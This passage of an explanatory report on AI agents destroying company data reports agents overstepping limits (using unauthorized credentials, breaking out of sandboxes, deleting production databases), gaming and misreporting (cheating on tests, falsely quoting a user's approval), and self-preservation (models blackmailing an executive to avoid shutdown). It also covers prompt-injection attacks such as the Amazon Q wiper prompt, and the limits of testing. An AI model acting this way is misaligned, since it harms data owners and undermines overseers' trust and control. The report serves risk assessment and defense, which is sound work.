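The agent's answer is weak evidence of why it acted. A language model writes such an answer from the record of the session and from the question, which in this case probably made it clear that something had gone badly wrong. The record contains the command the agent sent and any reasoning it wrote down beforehand. The rest is a plausible explanation, and the model might well have produced a similar one if the real cause had been different. The answer also overstates the case against the agent, because the rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of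 code, and deleting a storage volume isn't a git command.

Agents can also be wrong about simpler matters, as Replit's was about the rollback. Kaya and colleagues had agents work on the databases of an invented shop and compared their final reports with the actual damage. In at least 20% of the trials with damage, the agent left no usable report, usually because it reached its turn limit before writing one. At least 4% of the reports that agents did write missed or denied the damage. The models were small and anyone can download them, so leading models may do better, but an IT department would still be wise to reconstruct an incident from its own logs.

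To test causes, Wang and colleagues rebuilt each incident offline in two versions that differed only in the cause that the original report blamed. In both versions of the Replit case, the agent's task was to fix a bug in an application under a code freeze. In one version, the application's tests used the production database, so running them wiped it. In the other, the tests used a temporary database. Current models destroyed production data in about half of the runs where the tests used the production database, and in none of the 15 runs where they used the temporary one.

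Across all 108 such reconstructions, agents built on five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs. Without the blamed cause, they repeated it in at most 1%. Wang and colleagues couldn't see the companies' logs, so their results show that the blamed cause can produce the harm but don't confirm that it did in the original incidents. They also built every reconstruction around a known trap, so the 18% to 33% isn't a failure rate for everyday work.

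They then tried adding text after each result that an agent received from its tools. A warning that named both the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would drop the production database, reduced harm for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard, harm stayed between 83% and 98%. These rates were apparently so high because the experiment used reconstructions that the models usually failed. Most of the harm also remained when the added text repeated the rule against changes, or named the hazard without its consequence.

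This is fairly good evidence that the agents in these reconstructions were faulty rather than hostile. An agent trying to destroy the data would have had no reason to stop when it learned that its next command would do so. The same finding helps explain why the instructions at Replit failed. An agent can try to follow a rule against changing the database and still wipe it by running tests, if it doesn't work out what the tests do.

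Backups are particularly vulnerable to this kind of mistake because they can look like clutter. In one task set by Kaya and colleagues, the agent had to remove everything an application didn't use, and the list of things to keep left out a backup copy of the orders table. In another, the agent had to free up disk space. In 215 of the 392 trials with a permanent loss on databases in their default setup, that backup copy was the only thing lost. Deleting it was a reasonable way to follow the first task's instruction, though a person might have asked first.

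The PocketOS agent is harder to classify. It was faulty in that it was apparently mistaken about which data the volume held. But taking a token from an unrelated file wasn't a slip. The agent used access nobody had granted it for the task because that helped it get past an obstacle, as OpenAI's test agents did on a much larger scale when they broke into Hugging Face.

Kaya and colleagues saw similar behavior when they gave agents accounts with limited rights and left an administrator's credential in a database table. In 24 of 4,032 trials, an agent read the credential and used it, mostly after the database had refused a request. That is rare, but most agents never came across the credential. Qwen3.5-9B came across it in 70 trials and used it in 20 of them.

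So a department that plans only for clumsy agents might overlook a failure that has already happened, because it might assume, as PocketOS presumably did, that an agent working in staging can damage only staging. To find out what the agent can damage, the department has to list every credential the agent could find, including those meant for other purposes.

### How many cases are there?

Halamish and Tokarev, who work for the data security company Cyera, compiled one of the larger collections of AI incidents. They gathered 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, using incident databases, safety research, the security press and online forums. They used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the data, pick out the cases in which an AI system had caused damage and sort them into groups. Their research team then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases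 relevant to businesses, 188 of which involved no outside attacker.

The study counts 65 incidents of deletion and code destruction, overwhelmingly by coding agents that didn't have to ask for confirmation. Another 23 are silent failures, such as invented records or changes that undid people's work without anyone noticing at first. The silent failures may be more worrying for backups, because good copies can expire before anyone looks for them.

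The study's three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents. Their total of 218 matches neither the 188 cases without an attacker nor the 344 cases overall, and the study doesn't explain the difference. It also includes frozen robotaxis, which have little to do with an office agent, and gets the outcome at PocketOS wrong. Cyera sells protection against such losses, and *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) belongs to its series of posts about the problem it wants to tackle with a new product, Agent Guardian. None of this makes the 188 cases imaginary, but the number is best read as a rough one from an interested party.

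*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) examined 16,586 issues that users had filed on GitHub about AI coding tools. The issues were filtered for safety failures by the votes of three language models, which left 789 for people to read. They confirmed 547 failures during normal use. In 134 of these, an agent had carried out a destructive operation without authorization, and 170 led to some loss of data. More than 65% of the failures happened while the agent was fixing a bug or setting up and configuring a system, which is everyday work for an IT department.

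*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 events disclosed up to early September 2026. In 92 of them, something went wrong without an adversary, and 87 of those caused real harm. Some of the 92 involve self-driving vehicles and other physical machines, or people who acted on an AI system's advice. This report counts only generative AI systems that acted themselves, which leaves 38 cases, 34 of them with real harm. Like Cyera, the authors' employer sells security products for agents.

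The totals differ so much mostly because the researchers counted different things. For example, Al Hasan and Biswas count a user's complaint about a deleted folder even if no newspaper or incident database mentions it. But the studies all show that agents destroy data in ordinary use, without an attacker.

Agents also destroy data by overwriting files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 207 incidents and exploits involving files, found that 44% involved writing to files, 39% deleting them, and 17% leaking secrets. In the typical writing case, an agent replaces real content with placeholder text or empties the file. The file still exists, so an owner who only watches for missing files won't notice. Where the reports said whether the owner could recover the data, 23% described a total loss and another 17% a partial one.

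### What the reports leave out

None of these collections includes a count of the tasks that went well, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Suppose people report 100 deletions in a year. If agents with access to live data carried out 10 million tasks that year, there was one reported deletion per 100,000 tasks. If they carried out only 100,000, there was one per 1,000. A department might accept the first risk but not the second.

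The same gap makes trends hard to interpret. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a steep rise from December on, which they link to the spread of coding agents. If use grew faster than the number of reports, the risk per task fell. Kumar and colleagues warn against using their registry to estimate failure rates, because its contents depend on who publishes and people seldom report a safeguard that worked.

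Dramatic losses also get more attention. According to Leib, Crane's post about the nine-second deletion got more than 6.8 million views. Someone who recovers a folder from the recycle bin has little reason to write about it. The 40% of file losses that were partly or wholly permanent therefore probably overstates the share among all such accidents. But companies may keep embarrassing losses quiet, and nobody reports damage they haven't noticed, so the total number of accidents could be far higher than any of the counts.

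Some reports are wrong. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of their 253 records, usually to fix a number, a date or the name of a model. Two records conflicted with their sources altogether. One was based on a headline that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

The reports are an even poorer guide to how often agents are hostile. "No attacker" means that nobody found an outsider behind the incident, which leaves open why the agent chose the action. People notice when an agent deletes a database, but an agent that altered a few records a night, like the one in the earlier example, might never be reported, or might be reported as a bug. The cases are good evidence that ordinary mistakes can destroy both live data and the backups next to it, but they don't show that a department needs to plan only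 for mistakes.

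## Can an outsider turn a well-behaved agent against its owner?

No attacker was involved when PocketOS and Replit's customer lost their data. An outsider can cause such a loss on purpose through prompt injection, as in the earlier example of the planted support ticket, even if the model is not hostile.

### One stream of text

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When an agent handles a ticket, the software around the model combines the company's instructions and the ticket's text into one prompt, so a command in the ticket reaches the model in the same form as a command from the company.

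*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 NCSC post by David C, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve them for an interview, and the model may follow that instruction.

Security staff often compare this with SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A website might ask for a surname and paste the answer into a command that looks up the customer. A visitor who types a surname followed by a second command may get the database to run both. Such attacks led to breaches at Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government in the 2010s, according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*.

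Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries. The program gives the database a command with a gap where the surname belongs, and supplies the surname separately. The database treats that text only as a surname, so if a visitor types a command to delete the customer table, the database searches for a customer with that name instead of running the command.

A prompt has no such gap. A developer can put markers around a ticket and tell the model to treat everything between them as data, but the markers and the warning are tokens in the same sequence as the ticket. Developers can also train models to prioritize their instructions over anything in the data, or try to detect planted commands. David C expects these methods to make attacks less likely to work but not impossible, because they impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that "inherently does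 not distinguish between the two". He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword a command in endless ways.

For this reason he calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, such as Tymshare's compiler, but he argues that nobody can fully repair a model. His advice is therefore mostly about limiting the damage:

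- Assume that a successful attacker can do the worst that the agent's tools allow, and limit the agent with ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model's judgment.
- When the agent reads something from an outsider, cut its privileges to the ones that outsider would have.
- Log what the agent does. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal one early.
- Distrust any product that promises to "stop" prompt injection.
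- If the remaining risk is too high, consider not using a model for the job.

Following this advice can make agents less useful. The Record mentions one proposed solution whose author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

David C, discussing current models, says only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. OpenAI also conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

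### The altered Amazon Q extension

Many prompt injections try to steal information, but in July 2025 someone tried to use one to destroy data on a large scale. They added it to the extension that lets developers use Amazon Q, Amazon's AI coding assistant, in the code editor Visual Studio Code. Users had installed the extension more than 964,000 times by then, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025). That total covers every version, and the altered one may have reached far fewer people.

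The attacker got in through the extension's public source code on GitHub. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the system that built the extension held a GitHub token with too much access. The attacker used this token to add code, which the release process automatically included in version 1.84.0, released on July 17. Someone who claimed responsibility told the news site 404 Media that they had submitted a proposed change and received "admin credentials on a silver platter".

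The added code would have started Amazon's command-line agent and given it a prompt. JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) summarizes the prompt as asking the agent to produce commands for wiping cloud resources and the computer it was running on.

AWS changed its account of the harm within two days. On July 23, it wrote that someone had attempted a "potentially unapproved code modification", which had not affected any production services or users. On July 25, it acknowledged that the malicious code had gone out with the extension, but said that a syntax error had kept the code from running, so it had changed nothing on customers' systems. AWS withdrew that version of the extension and told everyone who had it to remove it.

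If Amazon is right, customers were unharmed because the attacker made a programming mistake. It's unclear what the agent would have done if the code had worked. The prompt would have reached it as a request from its user, so training to ignore commands in documents would not have applied. The agent would have had to refuse the request itself, and administrators sometimes have good reasons to wipe a machine.

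### How often do attacks succeed?

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) showed that adaptive attacks, which an attacker adjusts to the defense, could bypass published defenses against prompt injection. A defense that does well against a fixed list of known attacks may still fail against someone who keeps trying new ones.

The models were also fairly easy to attack. When the security company Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Some rival models did much worse, with rates as high as 92%.

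The figures for 2026 are much lower. Developers publish them in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports results on a newer benchmark that Gray Swan built with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several developers. In each of its 28 scenarios, an attacker plants text to make an agent do irreversible harm, such as leaking or destroying data. The testers used 1,130 attacks that had worked well across different models.

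A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. Given the same 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, but it tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the other companies' models may have had some.

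Anthropic also ran adaptive tests, in which attackers refine their attacks by interacting with the models. In the table, each percentage is the share of all attempts that succeeded, and the number in brackets is how many scenarios had at least one success. The models used extended thinking, meaning they reasoned at length before acting.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 5 | Opus 5 with safeguards |
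| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing code | 200 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Using a web browser | 10 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 29.7% (71 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

The safeguards for coding and screen use were probes, which check the output of the agent's tools and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. In the browser tests, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

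The zero in the last row is impressive, but 129 scenarios are too few to rule out occasional successes. Even if attacks could succeed in 2.3% of such scenarios, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 129. The attacker in the coding tests had practiced on earlier models, so one that practiced on Opus 5 itself might do better.

A good result in one setting may not carry over to another. Mythos 5 was slightly better than Opus 5 at resisting attacks while writing code, but about eight times worse while using a browser. Upgrading doesn't always help either. Before adding safeguards, Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings.

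Still, models have continued to become more robust. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on the Gray Swan benchmark. Progress in cheaper models matters too, because companies often use them for repetitive work. Pogorelec (2026) reports such progress with Claude Haiku 5.5 in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows why these figures don't cover every attack. The model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but when the malicious request came from the user, it refused less often than any other model in the comparison. The planted prompt in Amazon Q would have arrived as a user's request, so a low rate of successful injections would have given little assurance that the agent would refuse it.

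### Why repeated attempts matter

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At the 0.2% measured for Opus 5, the chance of at least one success would be about 18% after 100 attempts and 86% after 1,000.

Real attempts aren't independent, so these figures are usually too high. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of fifteen would have succeeded about 38% of the time, but the measured figure was 20%. The gap was larger for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through the screen. VentureBeat reports a success rate of 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Eight independent attempts would have reached that rate.

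Some situations are much easier to attack than others. In the browser tests, just under 50 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards, all of them in 11 of the 129 scenarios. Within those 11, more than 40% of attempts succeeded. An IT department can't tell from the overall success rate of 3.7% in the system card whether its own agent will face situations like those 11.

Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its agent, and that repeated attempts make them easier to catch. This is a fair point about an agent the company built for itself, but a weaker one about a popular coding tool, because an attacker can get a copy and practice on it in private. Anthropic also notes that text planted on a public web page can affect any agent that reads it, so an attacker who doesn't care who the victim is can make thousands of attempts with one page.

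### A reason that doesn't depend on the model's aims

Even an agent whose model has good aims will occasionally mistake an attacker's instruction for a legitimate one if it reads text that outsiders can write. The attacker can then direct it to do anything its credentials allow. An IT department therefore has to plan for hostile actions by its agents, even if it is certain that the model itself isn't hostile.

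This seems to be the strongest reason for ordinary IT departments to plan for such actions, because people have already carried out these attacks and the argument doesn't depend on what AI models want.

The success rates in the table fell by a factor of eight to 13 between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Better training may be all the protection an agent needs if the worst it can do is put a ticket in the wrong queue. An agent that can delete a company's only copy of its customer records needs more, because a single successful attack is enough to lose them.

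The argument doesn't justify every precaution against a hostile agent, though. Cutting an agent's privileges while it reads a stranger's ticket protects against the stranger, but not against an agent that decides to cause harm while working on something else. To manipulate an agent, someone has to get a message to it, and a department can try to block the channels that carry such messages.

### Agents that read only vetted material

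One objection is that many office agents never browse the web or read strangers' emails, so they may not need this caution. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supports the general idea. It reviews 128 papers on agent security and grades agents by whether they use no outside data, only sources fixed in advance, or anything at all. The more freely an agent takes in outside data, the more easily an attacker can plant something in that data.

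The objection is right about an agent that really does read only vetted material. But material that looks internal often contains text from outside.

A company's own software writes its server logs, for example, but it copies in some of what visitors send, such as the requested address, the browser name or the username from a failed login. Anyone on the internet can therefore put a few words into a log without breaking into anything, and an agent that searches the log for errors may read them. Giving the agent only counts and error codes removes most of the risk, but it also removes some of the detail the agent may need to find the fault.

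Support tickets are riskier still, since outsiders often write them. Limiting the agent to tickets from the company's own employees would help, but employees paste customers' emails and error messages into their tickets, and the agent reads those too.

Software packages are probably the hardest to vet. A coding agent may read a package's documentation, code comments and error messages, all written by people unknown to the company. Kim and colleagues also describe attacks that need no planted instruction, in which the agent installs a malicious package as part of its normal work and the package's code does the damage.

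Staff can check one version of a package, but the next version may be different. The altered Amazon Q extension was an official release from a well-known supplier, and many companies would have considered it vetted. Human reviewers can also miss malicious instructions. In October 2025, AWS acknowledged in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) that a malicious file could plant instructions in its coding tools if a user had the agent open the file. In some cases, invisible characters could help disguise the instructions, so someone who read the file first might well have approved it.

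Some agents pass the test. For example, an agent that moves backups between volumes on a schedule might read only disk sizes and dates produced by the storage system. An attacker would have to compromise that system or a supplier to plant an instruction there, and could then probably do the damage without the agent. Prompt injection therefore adds little to the case for caution with such an agent, and the owner mainly has to judge how far to rely on the model itself.

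## How much assurance does a model's training give?

The best argument for relying on a model is that it can judge situations no written rule covers. Suppose a company lets its agent delete anything in a folder for temporary files, and someone has saved the only copy of this month's payroll there. A permission check would allow the deletion, but a well-trained model might recognize the file and ask before deleting it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much the same in Wang and colleagues' reconstructed incidents, nearly always avoiding the harm once a note explained what its next command would destroy.

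Training also covers everything the agent does, without any setup by the customer. Someone has to define permissions for each system, and a small company may have nobody who can. Permissions don't help much when the agent needs a dangerous power to do its job. An agent that corrects customer records has to be able to change them, so the company depends on the model to change them correctly.

Measured behavior has also improved in areas other than prompt injection. Anthropic deliberately weakens a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to keep a program away from other systems, and tests whether its models stay inside. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5, from June 2026, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. The rate was 3.3% for Opus 5.5, from September, and 3.1%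 for Mythos 5.2, from November.

Newer models also misreport their own work less often. Anthropic compared training sessions on a shared set of tasks. The final report clearly contradicted the model's actions in 0.59% of sessions for Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS agent, and in 0.18% for Mythos 5.1.

### What a customer receives

Customers can't inspect a model's training, but they can read the developer's rules for how its models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude or OpenAI's Model Spec. These rules describe what the developer is aiming for, and system cards describe how close a particular model came in tests.

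The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. (Fable and Mythos share one underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards against misuse, so that anyone can use it.) To look for bad behavior, Anthropic had other models question and provoke Mythos 5.1 in about 4,100 sessions, based on about 2,100 scenario descriptions, mostly written by people. A judge model then scored each session on several dozen points, such as whether Mythos 5.1 had ignored explicit limits or taken drastic steps that the user hadn't asked for.

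In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 ignored explicit limits less often than earlier models, but it was slightly more willing than Opus 5 to go ahead without a required human approval. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models, and a department could use them to choose between these two. It couldn't use them to estimate how often its own agent will destroy data, because Anthropic chose many of the scenarios to be difficult.

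Anthropic also rates the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models. In August 2026 it raised this rating from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Its *Risk Report* (2026) gives the argument for the rating and lists the argument's weak points, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with the "low" rating for the latest model, but thinks such ratings are ultimately "a function of vibes". The rating covers only catastrophic harm, so it could be correct even if a company lost its whole customer database.

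A customer's request may also be answered by a different model from the one they chose. When Fable's filters block a request about hacking or biology, an older model takes over. According to Pogorelec, Opus 4.8 handles cybersecurity and Opus 5 handles biology. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with these substitutes behaved slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone. In one set of prompt injection tests on coding tasks, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Those tests involved attacks, so the share is probably much lower in normal office work, but an agent that handles a company's security could trigger the filters fairly often.

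### Rates from 100% to under 0.01%

Published rates of misbehavior vary enormously, even among Claude models:

| Behavior | Setting | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing login details | A login screen, with no password supplied | Every Claude model tested, in 100% of runs |
| Using credentials or files from outside the sandbox | A deliberately weakened sandbox | 39% of scenarios (Mythos 5), 3.3% (Opus 5.5), 3.1% (Mythos 5.2) |
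| Unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations | A hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards | 9 of 43 runs (Mythos 5) |
| Cheating that earned a reward | A large set of coding tasks used in training | About 0.06% of sessions (Mythos 5.1), 0.12% to 0.44% (older models from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5) |
| Searching for or using forbidden credentials | All training tasks | 0.43% of sessions (Mythos 5.1) |
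| Getting around restrictions to finish a user's task | Anthropic's internal use and tests | Under 0.01% of monitored responses (Fable 5.1) |

The hacking exercise was a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately turned on internet access (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). The cheating figures count only cases in which a model took answers or hidden tests from outside the task and training rewarded the model for doing so. Attempts were far more common. On the tasks that Mythos 5.1 shared with other recent models, Anthropic flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of sessions. Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate.

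The login result shows how training can reinforce the wrong behavior. Some of the practice tasks for Mythos 5.1 opened on a login screen but didn't include a password, and the model did better if it guessed one. Anthropic then tried similar tasks that hadn't had this flaw in training. All its models guessed passwords on those tasks too, and Mythos 5.1 tried something more extreme in about 20% of runs. Anthropic found that around half of its practice tasks for operating a computer either rewarded such shortcuts or left room for them. It has removed those tasks from future training until it can improve them.

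The PocketOS agent did something similar when it ran into a credential problem and looked for another token. Nobody has shown that flawed practice tasks caused this.

A model can misuse a stray credential only if it comes across one. The sandbox tests were built to provide that opportunity, so the figures in the table aren't failure rates for ordinary work. If one office task in 1,000 presented the agent with both an obstacle and a stray credential, a model that misuses the credential 3.1% of the time in that situation would do so in about one task in 32,000. At 39%, it would be about one in 2,600. A department can't easily measure how often its agent meets such situations, but it can make them rarer by removing old tokens.

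Cheating is also different from destroying data. An agent that finds the answer to a programming test online has broken the test's rules but hasn't deleted anything. The count of cheating cases also depends on what the reviewers notice. NIST, which looked for cheating in records of earlier tests, warns that its figures reflect what its tool detected and aren't an absolute claim about any model.

The lowest figure in the table also needs careful interpretation, because it is a rate per response and an agent may need many responses to finish one task. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and a task took 100 responses, about 1% of tasks would include an incident.

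### What a clean record proves

Suppose a department wants evidence that its agent will destroy data in no more than one task in 100,000. It gives the agent realistic test tasks and counts the failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would still turn up 5% of the time:

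(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. So p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

After 300 trials without a failure, the department can be reasonably confident that the failure rate is below 1%. To be as confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, it needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it needs about 474,000 trials in total, with no other failures.

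The same arithmetic applies to an agent's record in everyday use. If an agent has done 10,000 tasks in a year without losing data, the upper bound on its loss rate is three per 10,000 tasks. At the same workload, it could still lose data an average of three times a year.

Anthropic's 4,100 sessions have this limitation too. If a particular behavior had appeared in none of them, the upper bound on its rate would be about one in 1,400, and only for that mix of difficult scenarios. The true bound would be higher because many sessions shared a scenario and so weren't independent. Anthropic accepts that some behaviors are too rare to describe well with any feasible number of tests, and calls this an inherent limitation of testing behavior.

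A reasonable objection is that developers have far more data than any customer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million records of tests, training sessions and other model activity. Anthropic looked for cases in which a model had used an unplanned internet connection to break into somebody else's system, and found four.

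Four incidents in 481 million records is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because a model without internet access couldn't have broken into anything outside. The first stage of the search flagged only 9.2 million records for signs of access, and nobody knows how many of those gave the model a real opportunity. The search could also have missed incidents. An earlier search of about 141,000 records found only three of the four because it missed a set of tests that turned out to have internet access.

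Developers' data is still better evidence than a customer could collect alone, and it indicates that frequent, serious misbehavior is unlikely in similar settings. But a customer can't use it to determine a failure rate for an agent with different tools and instructions and access to the customer's systems.

### When the trials don't match the job

The rule of three applies only if the trials are like the work the agent will do. If a department tests an agent on a copy of its systems where everything works, it learns little about how the agent will behave when a backup fails halfway, a password has expired and a manager wants the job finished by five.

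Impossible tasks seem especially good at exposing unsafe behavior. Anthropic found that models sometimes look for a way out of their sandbox when they can't finish a task inside it, and it lists such tasks among the likely gaps in its testing. It also does little testing of very long tasks or of several agents working together, both of which are common in IT work. In September 2026 it acknowledged that outside testers, not its own tests, had caught the recent incidents.

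One of those testers ran thousands of trials with Fable 5.1, and in one of them the model read files outside its sandbox. The tester then checked older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing on the same test. Anthropic rated the incident as minor because the model hadn't hidden what it did or changed anything outside the test. Even so, no one had noticed the earlier case until the later one led the tester to check.

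Even the people who run a test can be wrong about its conditions. In all four break-ins found by the large search, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the model to the open internet. An IT department could easily make a similar mistake with a staging environment, and the loss of PocketOS's live database began in one.

Real instructions can also be looser than those in a test. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

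Model updates cause a more practical problem. A department whose agent does 1,000 tasks a day would need 300 days to collect 300,000 trials, but Anthropic published system cards for five leading models between June 9 and November 9, 2026. If the department switches to a new model, the old trials are weak evidence of how the new one will behave, unless someone can show that the two behave alike. Staying with the old model would keep the record intact but miss improvements like the fall from 39% to 3%. Switching is usually the better choice, but a department that keeps switching will never build a long record for the model it is using.

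### Models that suspect a test

Test results are also less informative if a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. If a model recognized 90% of the trials as tests and always behaved well in those, only 30,000 of 300,000 clean trials would be informative, and the upper bound would rise from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. If it recognized every trial, the department would learn nothing about its behavior on the job.

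In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". It also checks for test awareness by giving another model tools that translate part of Claude's internal state into words. A judge then decides whether a suspicion of being tested was connected to something Claude chose to do. The judge found such a connection in 43% of the audit sessions for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures appear in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong by cheema (2026), who complains that Anthropic hardly estimates whether the suspicion made Claude behave better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair, because customers can't correct for the effect without knowing its direction.

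Other developers' models notice tests too. The post *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes an evaluation of Meta's Muse Spark by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In its written reasoning, Muse Spark named Apollo and called some of the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", meaning traps to see whether a model will misbehave. It mentioned being tested more often than any model Apollo had seen before.

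An older experiment suggests how large the effect could be. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at invented companies. In the best-known scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. In another version, Anthropic asked the model to consider whether the situation was real. Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs it judged to be real and 6.5% of those it judged to be tests.

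The setup was highly artificial. Anthropic had written the scenario to leave the model few other ways to prevent the shutdown, and had put the affair and the shutdown plan in the same small set of emails. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. The comparison also groups runs by what the model wrote, so it doesn't prove that suspicion caused the restraint. Opus 4 is several generations old, so its rates are weak evidence about the models that companies use now.

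More recent evidence from actual work shows milder misbehavior. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Fable 5.1, it found no openly malicious actions and no long-running deception. It did find the model getting around restrictions to finish users' tasks. In one case, the model quoted a user as approving a deletion, in words the user had never written.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has collected 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions (*Documented AI Agent Incidents*). In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and tried to deceive someone. A collection like this can't show how often such incidents happen, but it makes it hard to treat every harmful action as an innocent mistake.

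A model can also behave worse when it suspects it is being tested. When Anthropic examined an early version of Mythos 5.1, it found cases in which the model apparently thought its surroundings were fake and took an unauthorized action. Some bad test results may therefore exaggerate the danger, but a model that mistakes a real system for a simulation might take risks it would otherwise avoid. A department shouldn't tell an agent that it is working in a harmless test environment unless this is true.

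### Rarer attempts, but no limit on the loss

Suppose an agent does 10,000 tasks a year and can delete a company's only copy of its customer records. If it deleted them by mistake in one task in 1,000, the company could expect ten deletions a year, and nobody would use the agent. If it did so in one task in 100,000, the chance of a deletion in a year would be about 10%. Training can reduce the error rate that much, and without it most uses of agents wouldn't be practical.

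But making deletions rarer doesn't make each one less damaging. The company also can't be sure that the true rate is one in 100,000 rather than one in 10,000. At the higher rate, a loss within a year would be more likely than not.

If the company has a tested backup that the agent can't reach, it doesn't need to know the rate so precisely. If the agent damaged the data, the company would lose the changes made since the last backup and the time spent restoring the data, whether the model was careless, manipulated or hostile. The company would still depend on the model's training to prevent actions that a backup can't undo, such as sending an email to the wrong customer.

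## Does the comparison with a human insider hold?

Companies have always had to give dangerous access to people whose future behavior they can't verify. Security staff call these people insiders, and the programs for managing them may be a model for managing AI agents.

The official US definition of an insider threat includes accidental harm. *Defining Insider Threats*, a guide from the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, covers insiders who use their authorized access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. That includes both a saboteur and an employee who mistypes an address and emails a confidential document to a competitor. But the guide defines an insider as "any person" with authorized access or inside knowledge, so its wording leaves out software.

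### How insider-risk programs work

Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute describe the usual measures in the *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*. The institute's CERT division has collected more than 3,000 cases in which a court convicted an insider or found them liable.

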